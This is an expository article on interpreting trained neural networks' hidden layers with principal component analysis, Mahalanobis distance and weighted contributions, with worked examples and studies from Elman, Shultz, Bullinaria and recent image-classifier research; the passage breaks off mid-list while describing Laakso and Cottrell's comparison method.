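# Reading a trained network's hidden layer with principal components and Mahalanobis distance

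## Hidden activations as points in space, and two ways to measure them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that passes numbers through layers of simple units. A classifier is a network that sorts its inputs into categories, such as photographs into kinds of animal, or descriptions of actions into permissible and impermissible. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate values. Training produces these values, and no programmer decides what any of them represents. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to explain a network's classifications by treating the intermediate values as coordinates, so that each input becomes a point in a space. They can then study what the network has learned by looking at which points lie close together and in what directions they spread.

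Most of this measuring uses two statistical tools. Principal component analysis, which Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling developed in the early twentieth century, finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936 in work on comparing skulls, measures how far a point is from a cluster of points, adjusting for the cluster's shape. Both methods work on any table of numbers. This makes them convenient, but it also causes most of the difficulty in interpreting their results, because neither takes into account how the network goes on to use its hidden activations.

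### A classifier with one hidden layer

The smallest network of interest has three layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe a case. Each unit in the next layer, the hidden layer, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function, to produce the unit's activation. *Learning to See Analogies* (Blank, 1997) uses the logistic function f(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which was typical at the time and maps any total s to a value between 0 and 1. The output units do the same calculation with the hidden activations as their inputs.

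The curve lets the hidden layer recode the inputs, so that cases which need the same answer may end up with similar activations even if their descriptions had little in common. If hidden units only added up their inputs, a single set of weights could replace the two, because two linear steps in a row amount to one. The usual training procedure, back-propagation, starts from random weights, compares the network's output with the desired output on each training case, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

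For any one input, the list of hidden activations is the activation vector. A network with 24 hidden units yields 24 numbers per input, and these fix a point in a space with 24 axes, one per unit. This is the activation space, which some authors call state space. The weights from the hidden layer to the output are the readout. For a choice between two classes the readout computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

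where the h's are the activations, the w's are the output weights and b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The places where the score is exactly zero form a flat boundary: a line if there are two hidden units, a plane if there are three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent beyond that. Moving a point parallel to the boundary leaves the score as it was, so a two-class readout responds to position along a single direction of activation space, however elaborate the arrangement of the points in the others. Networks with several hidden layers end in the same way. Their readout acts on the last hidden layer, the penultimate layer of the network, and researchers often take their measurements there.

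A network's weights are hard to interpret, even though together with the input they determine every output. Blank remarks that networks with non-linear hidden layers "lose perspicuity", and a single logistic unit shows why. Suppose some input adds 1 to the unit's total. If the total was 0, the activation rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If the total was already 5, the activation rises only from 0.993 to 0.998, and the output hardly changes. The effect of a weight therefore depends on the rest of the input. The numbering of the units is also arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units, along with the weights into and out of them, changes the table of weights but not how the network classifies. Twenty-four units can be ordered in about 6 × 10²³ ways. Distances between activation vectors are the same under all of these orderings, which is one reason to prefer a geometric description of the hidden layer.

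With two or three hidden units, one can plot the points directly. Blank writes that clusters in such a plot "presumably" reflect categories that the network has discovered. The hedge is fair, because the plot does not show what the readout does with a cluster. With more than three units, there are more axes than a plot can hold, and the usual way to choose a few is principal component analysis.

### Principal components

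For example, two hidden units might produce the activation vectors (5, 5), (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 4) for four inputs. We use whole numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Logistic units cannot output values above 1, but many modern units have no upper limit.

We first centre the data by subtracting the mean activation vector, here (3, 3), from each of the four vectors, which leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). We then compute the covariance matrix, which has one row and one column per unit. Its diagonal holds each unit's variance, the average of its squared centred activations. Both units have variance (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The entry for a pair of different units is the average product of their centred activations, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Here it is (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5, so the covariance matrix S has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Many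 programs divide by one less than the number of points, which multiplies the whole matrix by a constant but changes neither the components nor their shares of the variance.

Now look for the direction along which the points vary most. A direction is a vector a of length 1, and the variance of the points along it works out as aᵀSa. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that maximising this quantity, with the length held at 1, leads to the equation

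S a = λ a

The vectors that satisfy it are the eigenvectors of S. Multiplying an eigenvector by S scales it by a factor λ without turning it. This factor, its eigenvalue, equals the variance of the points along it. In the example, the eigenvalues solve λ² − 5λ + 4 = 0, which gives 4 and 1. The eigenvector for 4 is (1, 1)/√2, the diagonal along which both units rise and fall together. The eigenvector for 1 is (1, −1)/√2, along which one unit rises as the other falls. These are the first and second principal components, and they lie at right angles. Their variances add up to 5, as do the two units' own variances of 2.5 each, so the first component explains 80% of the variance.

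The last step is projection, which multiplies a centred vector by a component to give the point's score, its coordinate along that component. The point (5, 5), centred to (2, 2), scores 2.83 on the first component and 0 on the second, while (4, 2), centred to (1, −1), scores 0 and 1.41. The signs are arbitrary because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, so a plot of scores can be flipped left to right from one program to another. The same procedure on 24 units yields 24 components, ranked by eigenvalue. How many to keep is a matter of judgement. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the variance as a common, if subjective, cut-off, but a researcher who wants a plot often keeps only two or three components, whatever percentage they explain.

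A researcher also has to work out what each component represents. Jolliffe and Cadima give an example using nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component explains 78.8% of the variance and gives all nine measurements the same sign, so they interpret it as overall size. The second explains 16.7% and gives the three length measurements the opposite sign from the six that concern height and width, so they interpret it as an aspect of shape. These interpretations are persuasive because each measurement already had a known meaning. Nobody knows in advance what a hidden unit means, so a researcher has to name a component of hidden activations by looking at which inputs score high on it and which score low.

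### Distance from a cluster

Straight-line, or Euclidean, distance treats every direction in activation space alike. Whether an offset is remarkable, though, depends on how much the cluster already varies in that direction. Mahalanobis distance builds this in. The formal definition in IUPAC's *Mahalanobis distance*, a glossary entry from the international union of chemists, runs from an object x to the centroid, or mean, m of a class with covariance matrix S:

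D = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

With one variable, the Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation. With many variables, the inverse matrix S⁻¹ does this scaling and also accounts for correlations between the variables.

The link with principal components appears as soon as one writes S in terms of its eigenvectors. Put the eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of a matrix Λ that has zeros elsewhere. Then S = VΛVᵀ. Because the columns of V have length 1 and lie at right angles, the inverse of V is its transpose, and so S⁻¹ = VΛ⁻¹Vᵀ. Substituting this into the definition gives

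D² = (x − m)ᵀ V Λ⁻¹ Vᵀ (x − m)

But Vᵀ(x − m) is just the list of the point's scores y₁, y₂, … on the components, and Λ⁻¹ divides by the eigenvalues. Hence

D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … = Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ

*Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance* (Oursland, 2024) gives the same derivation and interprets the distance as a number of standard deviations. Along each principal component, the point lies some number of standard deviations from the mean, and the Mahalanobis distance is the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers.

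In the four-point example, the offsets (2, 2) and (2, −2) from the mean both have a Euclidean length of 2.83. The first lies wholly along the first component, so D² = 8/4 = 2 and D = 1.41. The second lies wholly along the second component, so D² = 8/1 = 8 and D = 2.83, twice as far. The offset (2, 2) belongs to one of the original points, while (2, −2) would put one unit at 5 and the other at 1, a far more lopsided combination than any in the data. *The Mahalanobis distance* (De Maesschalck, Jouan-Rimbaud and Massart, 2000) gives an example with 20 simulated points and two correlated variables. Two of the points lie 2.35 and 2.41 from the centre by Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.21 and 0.95, because the first point sits off to the side of a long, narrow cloud and the second sits along it.

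Dividing by λᵢ gives the largest weights to the directions in which the cluster varies least. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) point this out in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, a study of vision models (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning inputs of a kind absent from the training data). In the two-unit example, a squared score on the second component counts four times as much as the same squared score on the first. The effect can be much larger. When De Maesschalck and colleagues use all four variables of their simulated data, the last component explains only 3.3% of the variance. Yet for the point with the largest Mahalanobis distance, that component accounts for 80% of the squared distance, calculated from their table of scores. The same point ranks seventh of the 20 by Euclidean distance.

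A plot of the first two components has the opposite emphasis because it omits the low-variance directions. Anyone who applies both tools to the same hidden layer should therefore expect them to highlight different things. Computing the distance from only the leading components can also change it substantially. De Maesschalck and colleagues point out that the distance computed from component scores equals the original distance only when every component is included. In the two-unit example, dropping the second component reduces the distance of the offset (2, −2) to zero.

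### One point between two clusters

A classification problem has at least two clusters, which can either each have a covariance matrix estimated from their own points or all share a pooled one. Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, compute the pooled matrix as the average of the clusters' own matrices, weighted by the number of points in each. Deviations are measured from each cluster's own mean, so the distance between clusters does not count as spread.

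The choice decides the shape of the boundary between "nearer to the first cluster" and "nearer to the second". Multiply out the squared distance from x to either mean, and one of the terms is xᵀS⁻¹x, which depends on the point but not on the mean. Under a pooled covariance this term is the same for both clusters and cancels from the comparison. With m₁ and m₂ for the two means, what remains is

2(m₂ − m₁)ᵀ S⁻¹ x + constant = 0

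This is linear in x, with a weight for each hidden unit and a constant, so it has the form of a readout. The points at equal distance from both means therefore form a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) shows this geometrically with ellipses of equal Mahalanobis distance that grow around both means until they touch. Under a pooled covariance the ellipses have the same shape, and the boundary is their common tangent at the point of contact.

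With own covariances the two terms are xᵀS₁⁻¹x and xᵀS₂⁻¹x. They no longer cancel, and the boundary is quadratic, which in two dimensions means a curve such as an ellipse or a hyperbola, or in special cases a pair of lines. (Readers who check this against Ghojogh and Crowley's formula will find the inverse of a difference between covariance matrices where there should be a difference between inverses.)

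A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Cluster A has its mean at (0, 0), with variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Cluster B has its mean at (5, 0), with variances 0.25 and 1. Both clusters have zero covariance between the axes and contain the same number of points. A new point falls at (3, 0). Its second coordinate matches that of both means, so only the first axis matters. The standard deviations along that axis are 2 for A and 0.5 for B. The pooled variance is (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125, so the shared standard deviation is about 1.46.

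| Measure | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearer cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3 | 2 | B |
| Mahalanobis, own covariances | 1.5 | 4 | A |
| Mahalanobis, pooled covariance | 2.06 | 1.37 | B |

A linear readout with its boundary halfway between the means, at 2.5 on the first axis, also assigns the point to B. Pooling the covariances cannot change the Euclidean result here, since it divides both distances by the same 1.46. A point three units from A is typical of A, while a point two units from B is well outside B's normal range, and only distances computed with each class's own covariance reflect this.

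If both clusters follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, A is about 240 times as dense as B at (3, 0), so A is much more likely to be the source of the point. Density depends on a cluster's spread as well as the distance to it, because a tight cluster packs its points more densely. Ghojogh and Crowley's quadratic rule therefore includes the logarithm of each covariance matrix's determinant, which measures the volume over which the cluster spreads. Comparing distances alone omits this term. The omission doesn't change the answer at (3, 0), but it does at (3.9, 0), where the point is nearer to A by own-covariance distance (1.95 against 2.2) but more probable under B.

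The bare distances also divide the space in an odd way. In this example the boundary is a pair of vertical lines, at 4 and 6.67 on the first axis, and a point is nearer to B only if it lies between them. The point (8, 0) is beyond B on the side away from A, yet its distance is 4 from A and 6 from B. This happens because A is so wide and B so narrow.

The readout alone determines how the network classifies the point, and in the example it classifies the point as B. Own-covariance distance describes which cluster the point fits and has no effect on the classification. A point can fit one cluster but lie on the other cluster's side of the readout's boundary. Similarly, a killing that the philosopher Marcello Guarini's network for moral cases classifies as impermissible can count as more similar to the permissible cases. Inferring the network's classification from the nearest cluster, or the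 reverse, requires a further argument that the two agree.

A pooled covariance narrows the gap in one respect, since it yields a boundary of the same form as a readout. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) explain that for image classifiers, where the pooled version is common, Gaussian clusters with a shared covariance give class probabilities of exactly the form that a standard readout computes. But training need not arrive at the weights that the cluster means and the pooled covariance imply. Pooling can also discard what distinguishes the classes. *StatPatternRecognition*, a 2005 paper on software for particle physicists, describes two clusters with the same centre and different spreads, for which a linear rule is useless but a quadratic one can still work. According to the paper, if the data are Gaussian and there are enough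 points to estimate both covariance matrices reliably, the quadratic rule does at least as well as the linear one and usually better.

The same choice affects the principal components. The identity D² = Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ requires components computed from the matrix that defines the distance. Researchers plotting a hidden layer often compute components from all the points together, which counts the separation between clusters as variance. In the example, the variance of all points along the first axis is 8.375, with 2.125 from spread within the clusters and 6.25 from the distance between their means. Along the second axis it is 1. The first component of the whole set therefore runs from A to B and explains 89% of the variance, but within cluster B that axis is the direction of least variance. A short step from B's mean along the plot's main axis is therefore a large Mahalanobis distance under B's covariance,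 and the plot's percentages of explained variance don't show this.

### What the measurements assume

Jolliffe and Cadima note that principal component analysis, when used to describe data, requires no assumption about how the points are distributed. Its results depend on the units of measurement, however, and for hidden activations these are partly arbitrary. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their total when it is positive and zero otherwise. If we double all of such a unit's incoming weights, along with any constant in its total, and halve its output weights, the network classifies every input as before. But the unit's activations double, and their variance quadruples. In the four-point example, rescaling the first unit this way raises the first component's share of the variance from 80% to 88%. Mahalanobis distances stay the same, because the inverse covariance matrix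 compensates for the new scale. Scaling every unit to a variance of 1 before the analysis removes the dependence on scale, but it also counts a unit that barely varies as heavily as one that varies a great deal.

The variance along a component doesn't measure its influence on the output. Suppose the readout in the four-point example has weights 1 and −1 and no constant. The points (5, 5) and (1, 1), at opposite ends of the first component, both get a score of 0, while (4, 2) and (2, 4) get 2 and −2. Every difference in the output comes from the second component, which has 20% of the variance, so a plot of the first component alone would show nothing the readout uses.

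Mahalanobis distance suits a single, roughly elliptical cluster, because it uses only the cluster's mean and covariance matrix. Suppose a class consists of two tight groups, one around −3 and one around 3 on some axis. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 3, so a point at 0, where the class has no members, gets a distance of 0, while the members get distances of about 1. Ghojogh and Crowley state the same condition for their rules, which model each class as a single Gaussian.

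The cluster also needs enough points to estimate its covariance matrix, which has 300 distinct entries for 24 hidden units and 131,328 for 512. De Maesschalck and colleagues give the minimum as more points than variables, since otherwise the matrix has no inverse. They add that even then, strongly correlated variables can make it nearly impossible to invert. The minimum is far from sufficient. With 25 points in general position in 24 dimensions, the inverse exists, but every point comes out at the same distance from the mean, 4.8, however the points are arranged, because the estimated ellipsoid is fitted to those same points.

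Even with plenty of data, a Mahalanobis distance is hard to interpret without considering the number of dimensions. For a Gaussian cluster, the average D² equals the number of dimensions, so a typical member of a cluster in 24 dimensions lies about 4.9 from the mean. That distance would be extreme with two hidden units. Points used to estimate the covariance matrix also tend to have smaller distances than new points, because an outlier among them stretches the ellipsoid towards itself. De Maesschalck and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the mean and covariance without a suspect point before measuring its distance.

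## Small networks of the 1990s: components of activations and of weighted contributions

Elman (1991) made one of the earliest detailed uses of principal components on a hidden layer in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*. He trained a network to read sentences one word at a time and predict the next word. A small artificial grammar generated the sentences, such as "dog who boys feed sees girl", from a vocabulary of 23 items. Each word entered the network as a list of 26 numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so the input did not mark words as nouns or verbs, singular or plural. But good predictions depend on these distinctions. After "boy", for example, the grammar allows only a singular verb or "who". In the sentence above, "sees" has to agree with "dog", four words earlier, even though "boys feed" comes in between.

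Elman used a simple recurrent network, which copies its 70 hidden activations into a set of extra units after each word and feeds them back into the hidden layer with the next word. This makes the activation vector depend on the earlier words in the sentence as well as the current one. In pilot runs the network failed to learn when trained on complex sentences from the start, so Elman trained it on four successive sets of 10,000 sentences, in which the share with relative clauses rose from none to 75%. On new sentences, its predictions came close to the actual probabilities of the next word, with a mean cosine of 0.85 between the two vectors, where 1 would be a perfect match.

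Elman froze the weights, ran the training sentences through the network, and computed the principal components of the activation vectors. He then fed in a few test sentences and plotted the component scores after each word, so that each sentence traced a path through activation space.

On the second component, the paths for "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" differ slightly at the first word and merge at the verb. The paths for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and its plural counterpart stay apart throughout the shared words "who boys chase" and merge at the main verb. Elman concluded that this component helps mark whether the main subject is singular or plural. The gap lasts for as long as that information is needed, which supports his conclusion. Components 1 and 3 together separate subject nouns from object nouns, and they spread the verbs according to whether they require, allow or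 exclude an object. On components 1 and 11, the path for a relative clause has the same shape as the path for a main clause but lies to one side of it, and a clause embedded inside that one shifts the path again. This pattern degraded after about three levels of embedding.

Elman labelled the components by inspecting plots. Seventy components give 2,415 possible pairs, and he chose pairs that showed a grammatical pattern, including one component that ranks only eleventh by variance. He reports that the embedding pattern held for every sentence of the same grammatical form, but he did not alter a component to see whether the predictions changed. He also cautions that principal components are linear, while the next layer may combine them non-linearly. In one of his plots, two consecutive relative clauses at the end of a sentence follow different paths. The task does not require this distinction,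 because the network could treat the second clause as a repeat of the first and predict equally well, so a clear pattern in the hidden layer may have no effect on the output.

### Multiplying activations by weights

How much a hidden unit's variation matters depends on its output weights, which an analysis of activations ignores. Suppose two hidden units feed one output unit with weights 0.2 and 6, and the readout's constant is −3.1. Four inputs produce these values:

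| Input | Activation of unit 1 | Activation of unit 2 | Contribution of unit 1 | Contribution of unit 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 2.4 | −0.68 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 2.4 | −0.52 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 3.6 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 3.6 | 0.68 |

Unit 1 has a variance of 0.16 and unit 2 has 0.01. They do not vary together, so the first component of the activations lies along unit 1 and explains 94% of the variance. But unit 2 decides the class, because the score is negative when its activation is 0.4 and positive when it is 0.6. A plot of the first component would therefore mix the classes, putting A with C and B with D. The weighted contributions have variances of 0.0064 and 0.36, so their first component lies along unit 2 and explains 98% of their variance.

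In *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz and Elman trace the use of contributions to Sanger, who in 1989 applied them to a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. Sanger built a three-dimensional array with an entry for each combination of output unit, hidden unit and input, then ran principal component analysis on slices of it, one output unit or one hidden unit at a time. Sanger also multiplied each contribution by the sign of the correct output, so that a positive value always meant the contribution moved the output towards the correct answer.

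Shultz and Elman also wanted contributions because their networks had connections that skip layers. They trained the networks by cascade-correlation, which starts without hidden units and adds them one at a time, each in its own layer, choosing the unit whose activations correlate best with the remaining error. The inputs and all the hidden units connect directly to the output. Connections that skip layers do much of the computation, and an analysis of hidden activations misses whatever the inputs add directly. A table of contributions includes this direct effect because it has separate columns for the inputs.

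In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane (1994) replaced Sanger's array with a two-dimensional table that has one row per input pattern and one column per output weight. A network with four inputs, seven hidden units and two outputs, trained on 200 problems, gives a table of 200 rows and 22 columns, leaving aside the constants. Each entry is simply the product of a weight and an activation. Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994) had already dropped the sign of the correct output in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks* and found the results more informative. Leaving out the sign also makes sense in principle, because a network has no access to the correct answer when it classifies.

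The remaining choice is between the covariance matrix and the correlation matrix, which is the covariance matrix of the columns after each is scaled to a variance of 1. Shultz and colleagues prefer the covariance matrix because this scaling removes the weights. Multiplying a column by a positive constant does not change its correlations with the others, so a weight of 0.2 and a weight of 6 give the same correlations. In the two-unit example, the correlation matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each component explains 50% of the variance and the analysis does not show which unit matters.

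The squared distance between two rows of the table is a weighted sum of the squared differences in each sending unit's activation, where each weight is the sum of that unit's squared output weights. With the covariance matrix, analysing contributions is therefore equivalent to analysing activations after scaling each unit's axis by the square root of that sum. The arbitrary scale of rectified linear units does not affect the analysis, because rescaling a unit's activation and compensating in its output weights leaves its contributions unchanged.

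The stretching does not remove variation that cancels at the output. In the earlier four-point example with output weights 1 and −1, both axes stretch equally, so 80% of the variance in the contributions still has no effect on the score.

### Three small problems

Shultz and colleagues trained three cascade-correlation networks on each of three problems. They used how the eigenvalues fell off to decide how many components to keep, then applied varimax rotation. This rotates the retained components within the space they span so that each depends strongly on a few contributions and weakly on the rest.

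In the easiest problem, continuous XOR, a network must decide whether exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is above 0.55. The networks learned this from 100 input pairs and recruited five or six hidden units. In the network the paper describes in detail, three components explained 96.0% of the variance in the contributions. The largest (44.3%) separated positive from negative answers, and the other two (26.1% and 25.6%) followed x and y. In an earlier analysis by Shultz and Oshima-Takane, which used the correlation matrix, the first two components followed x and y, and the third separated positive from negative answers.

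In the arithmetic problem, the network receives two integers from 0 to 9, a comparison number and a signal to add or multiply. It has to decide whether the sum or product is greater than, less than or equal to the comparison number. Networks with seven or eight hidden units came very close to mastering 200 such problems. Four components explained 88.9% of the variance in one of them:

- Component 1 (51.1%) separated "greater than" from "less than", with "equal to" in between, at least for addition.
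- Component 2 (20.2%) separated multiplication from addition.
- Components 3 and 4 (10.6% and 7.0%) followed the two integers.

Shultz and colleagues checked the labels for components 3 and 4 by looking at the 20 problems with the most extreme scores. The first integer averaged 8.25 at one end of component 3 and 0.55 at the other.

In the hardest problem, the network must tell which of two interlocking spirals a point belongs to. Each spiral winds three times around the origin. The networks needed 12 to 16 hidden units. Six components explained 97.9% of the variance. The largest (40.7%) followed the x coordinate, but components 2 and 4 (20.7% and 9.8%) distinguished the spirals when plotted together, although a straight line through that plot misclassified 22 of the 194 points. The network classified every point correctly, so other components must have distinguished those 22.

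Sanger's sign also affected the results on the spirals. Every point (x, y) on one spiral has a mirror image (−x, −y) on the other, with the opposite score on every component. Multiplying by the sign of the correct output gives the two points the same scores. Shultz and Elman had used the sign, and their plots showed the symmetry of the spirals without separating them. Dropping the sign was not enough to separate the spirals, and only the analyses based on the covariance matrix did so.

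Some of these findings follow from how the table is constructed. The contributions to an output unit, plus a constant, add up to that unit's total, so the classification can always be recovered from the row sums. The analysis can also show whether the classification accounts for much of the variance, and for the spirals it does not account for the most. An input unit's contribution is the input multiplied by a fixed weight, so a component that follows x, or that separates adding from multiplying, may reflect only the direct connections rather than anything the hidden units compute. In the arithmetic network, the contributions of the input that signals the operation were strongly associated with component 2.

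All three networks for a given problem yielded similar components despite having different weights and numbers of hidden units, which counts in the method's favour. Shultz and colleagues suggest a stronger test, which they did not carry out. If a hidden unit contributes heavily to a component, removing it should impair whatever that component distinguishes.

### A network that reads aloud

Rosenberg's *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (1987) had already analyzed the hidden layer of the original NETtalk. It used clustering and factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, and found that the main distinction was between vowels and consonants. Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, asked whether such analyses also explain how a network pronounces individual words. The chapter extends a 1994 conference paper,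 *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*.

Bullinaria's network is a modified NETtalk with 300 hidden units. A word slides through a window of 13 letter positions, and the network outputs the sound of the letter in the middle. After training on 2,998 one-syllable words, it pronounced all of them correctly, including irregular ones such as "pint", and it scored 98.8% on 166 invented words. The task needs only about 30 hidden units. Bullinaria used ten times as many to simulate brain damage, because a network with spare units degrades gradually when it loses some.

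Hierarchical clustering joins the nearest points into groups and those groups into larger ones. It sensibly separated vowels, consonants and silent letters when applied to the average activation vectors of 65 letter-to-sound pairs. But it made systematic errors on single words, such as grouping "pint" with "tint", although the network produces different vowel sounds for them.

The first two principal components also separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, and misplaced many of the same irregular words. One reason is that the variance is spread over many components. The first three explain 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of it, or 24% in all. Even in a version of the network with 30 hidden units, they explain only 38%. Bullinaria also tried multi-dimensional scaling, which arranges points on a page so that the rank order of their distances matches the original as closely as possible. For the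 65 averages, the rank correlation with the true distances was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for two principal components. Irregular words moved to the edges of their clusters but remained a problem.

All these methods ignore the output weights, so Bullinaria next looked for the direction that best separates the long "i" of "pint" from the short "i" of "hit". Discriminant analysis finds the direction along which differences between the groups make up the largest share of the variance. With two groups, it gives the same weights as the boundary where the Mahalanobis distances to the two group means are equal, if both distances use the pooled covariance.

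With 160 words the separation was perfect, but it was also perfect when Bullinaria assigned the words to two groups at random, because 160 points in 300 dimensions can be separated however they are grouped. For all 511 training cases of the two sounds, the between-group share was 0.98 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones. The direction still misclassified new words that the network pronounced correctly.

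The most reliable direction came from the network's own output weights. Bullinaria projected the activation vectors onto the weights for each sound, which gives the output unit's total before the activation function. In a plot of the totals for long and short "i", the two groups separate cleanly, and the difficult words "pint", "hive" and "wind" (which has two pronunciations) lie nearest the border. The angle between this direction and the one from discriminant analysis was 113° in the 300-unit network and 24° in the 30-unit network, where 90° would mean no relation. A boundary based on cluster means and a pooled covariance can thus be far from the boundary the network uses. Bullinaria's explanation is that training pushes the two groups apart without having to make each one compact, because large differences in an output unit's total barely change its output once the total is far from zero.

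The output weights produce the network's decisions, so they necessarily agree with them, and this agreement is not a finding about the hidden layer. The distances from the border are informative, though. When Bullinaria simulated damage by shrinking all the weights, the points all drifted in one direction, and uncommon irregular words crossed the border first. The damaged network tended to pronounce these words as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, an acquired reading disorder, make the same kind of error. Bullinaria acknowledges that the method needs a separate output unit for each category and a single hidden layer.

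He also used contributions to study damage. If one contribution is larger than the total of all contributions to an output unit, removing it reverses the sign of the total. In a simpler network from earlier work with Nick Chater, every input pattern depended on at least one such contribution when the hidden layer was as small as the task allowed, but no pattern did when there were more than 150 hidden units.

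A plot with few dimensions can also make classes appear to overlap more than they do. Chang, Furber and Welbourne (2012), in *Modelling normal and impaired letter recognition*, trained a network with 50 hidden units to recognise letters from 18-by-18-pixel images. They plotted the first two components for the letters A to E, each in 41 combinations of font, size and case. A and C formed distinct clusters, while B, D and E appeared to overlap. They warn that the clusters may separate more clearly in a higher-dimensional space. Dropping components can reduce the distance between points but never increase it, so classes that are separated in the plot are also separated in the full space.

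Distances across all 50 hidden units were more useful. Letters with similar activation vectors were also the ones people tend to confuse in experiments with degraded images. Chang and colleagues then extracted eight components from the activations to find out which shapes the network had learned to detect. After rotation, these components together explained 86% of the variance. Chang and colleagues interpreted one as a round curve, as in G, O and Q, and another as a central vertical line, as in I and T. They add that these interpretations depend on the rotation.

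### Contributions in large image classifiers

Most hidden units in a deep network are many layers from the output, so they have no single output weight to multiply their activation by. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weight with a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the unit's activation changes. The simplest version multiplies the activation by the gradient. The paper's standard version, Integrated Gradients, changes the input from a baseline to the actual image in ten steps and adds up each unit's effect along the way. The contributions in a layer then sum to the total change in the output, apart from the error from using a limited number of steps. In a linear network with a baseline of zero, both versions reduce to weight times activation.

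Melander and colleagues call their method CODEC, short for contribution decomposition. It needs a single number as its target. For image classifiers, the target is the score of the highest-scoring class. For a model of the retina with several output cells, the target is how surprising the cells' joint response is, which depends on the response's squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean response. A positive contribution from a hidden unit then means the unit makes the response more unusual.

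The main test case was ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its hidden layers consist of channels, each of which applies the same pattern detector at every position in the image. Melander and colleagues summed the contributions within each channel for 50,000 images, producing a table much like that of Shultz and colleagues. In every layer they examined, fewer channels had sizeable contributions than sizeable activations. Contributions can be negative, unlike the activations of rectified linear units, so a strongly active channel may be lowering the score of the chosen class. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others. This link weakened with depth, as channels increasingly made only positive or only negative contributions.

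Principal components would have summarised the contributions poorly. Melander and colleagues averaged contributions and activations within each class and found that the contributions needed more components to explain 95% of the variance. They therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large set of patterns, or modes, and rebuilds each image's list of contributions from a few of them. These modes followed image classes more closely than modes learned in the same way from activations, particularly in the intermediate layers.

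They also ran the kind of removal experiment that Shultz and colleagues had proposed. For each class, they found the mode that correlated best with it, switched off the channels with the highest weights in that mode, and measured the network's accuracy. For the class "black widow", switching off 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-correlated modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Modes based on contributions identified such channels more reliably than modes based on activations, as one would expect, because a contribution already estimates a channel's effect on the output.

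The comparison gave a different result in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In the vectors passed from one block of layers to the next, modes based on activations correlated more strongly with image classes than modes based on contributions did. Yet in the deeper half of the network, switching off the channels chosen by an activation mode harmed other classes more than the class that the mode tracked. Melander and colleagues suggest that these channels may carry information about a class while suppressing it, as some inhibitory neurons do. Switching off channels chosen by contributions harmed the intended class more than it harmed others, although the effect was weaker than in ResNet-50.

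## Colour-naming networks: do different networks arrange cases alike?

Two networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights end up with different weights, and their hidden units may have nothing obvious in common. If each network also arranged its inputs differently, a plot of one network's activation space would explain only that network. Philosophers also had a reason to ask whether networks arrange their inputs alike, because Paul Churchland had based a theory of meaning on the geometry of hidden layers.

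Churchland proposed in the late 1980s that closeness in activation space is similarity of meaning, a view known as state-space semantics. Some psychological findings support it. People largely agree about which things resemble each other, they recognise a word faster just after a related one, and they treat some members of a category as more typical than others, much as some points lie nearer the middle of a cluster. Churchland also extended his approach to ethics, and Guarini later drew on it for his network of moral cases.

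In the theory's early form, a point's meaning came from the axes. Each hidden unit stood for some property, and its activation gave the degree to which the input had that property. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore criticized this in their 1992 book *Holism*. If two concepts are similar when they occupy similar positions in the same space, we need a way to tell when two people, or two networks, have the same space. At a minimum, the axes must match in meaning. But the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning, and it still has to do so for the axes. The problem is obvious when networks differ in size, since three axes cannot be paired one-to-one with ten.

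### Comparing distances instead of axes

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that nobody needs to match the axes. On their proposal, points in two networks represent the same things if they stand in the same distance relations to one another. Researchers could already compare networks by eye, by drawing a tree of clusters for each, but Laakso and Cottrell knew of no rigorous way to score the resemblance between two trees. They therefore worked with the distances directly:

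1. Run the same inputs through both networks and record the activation vectors.
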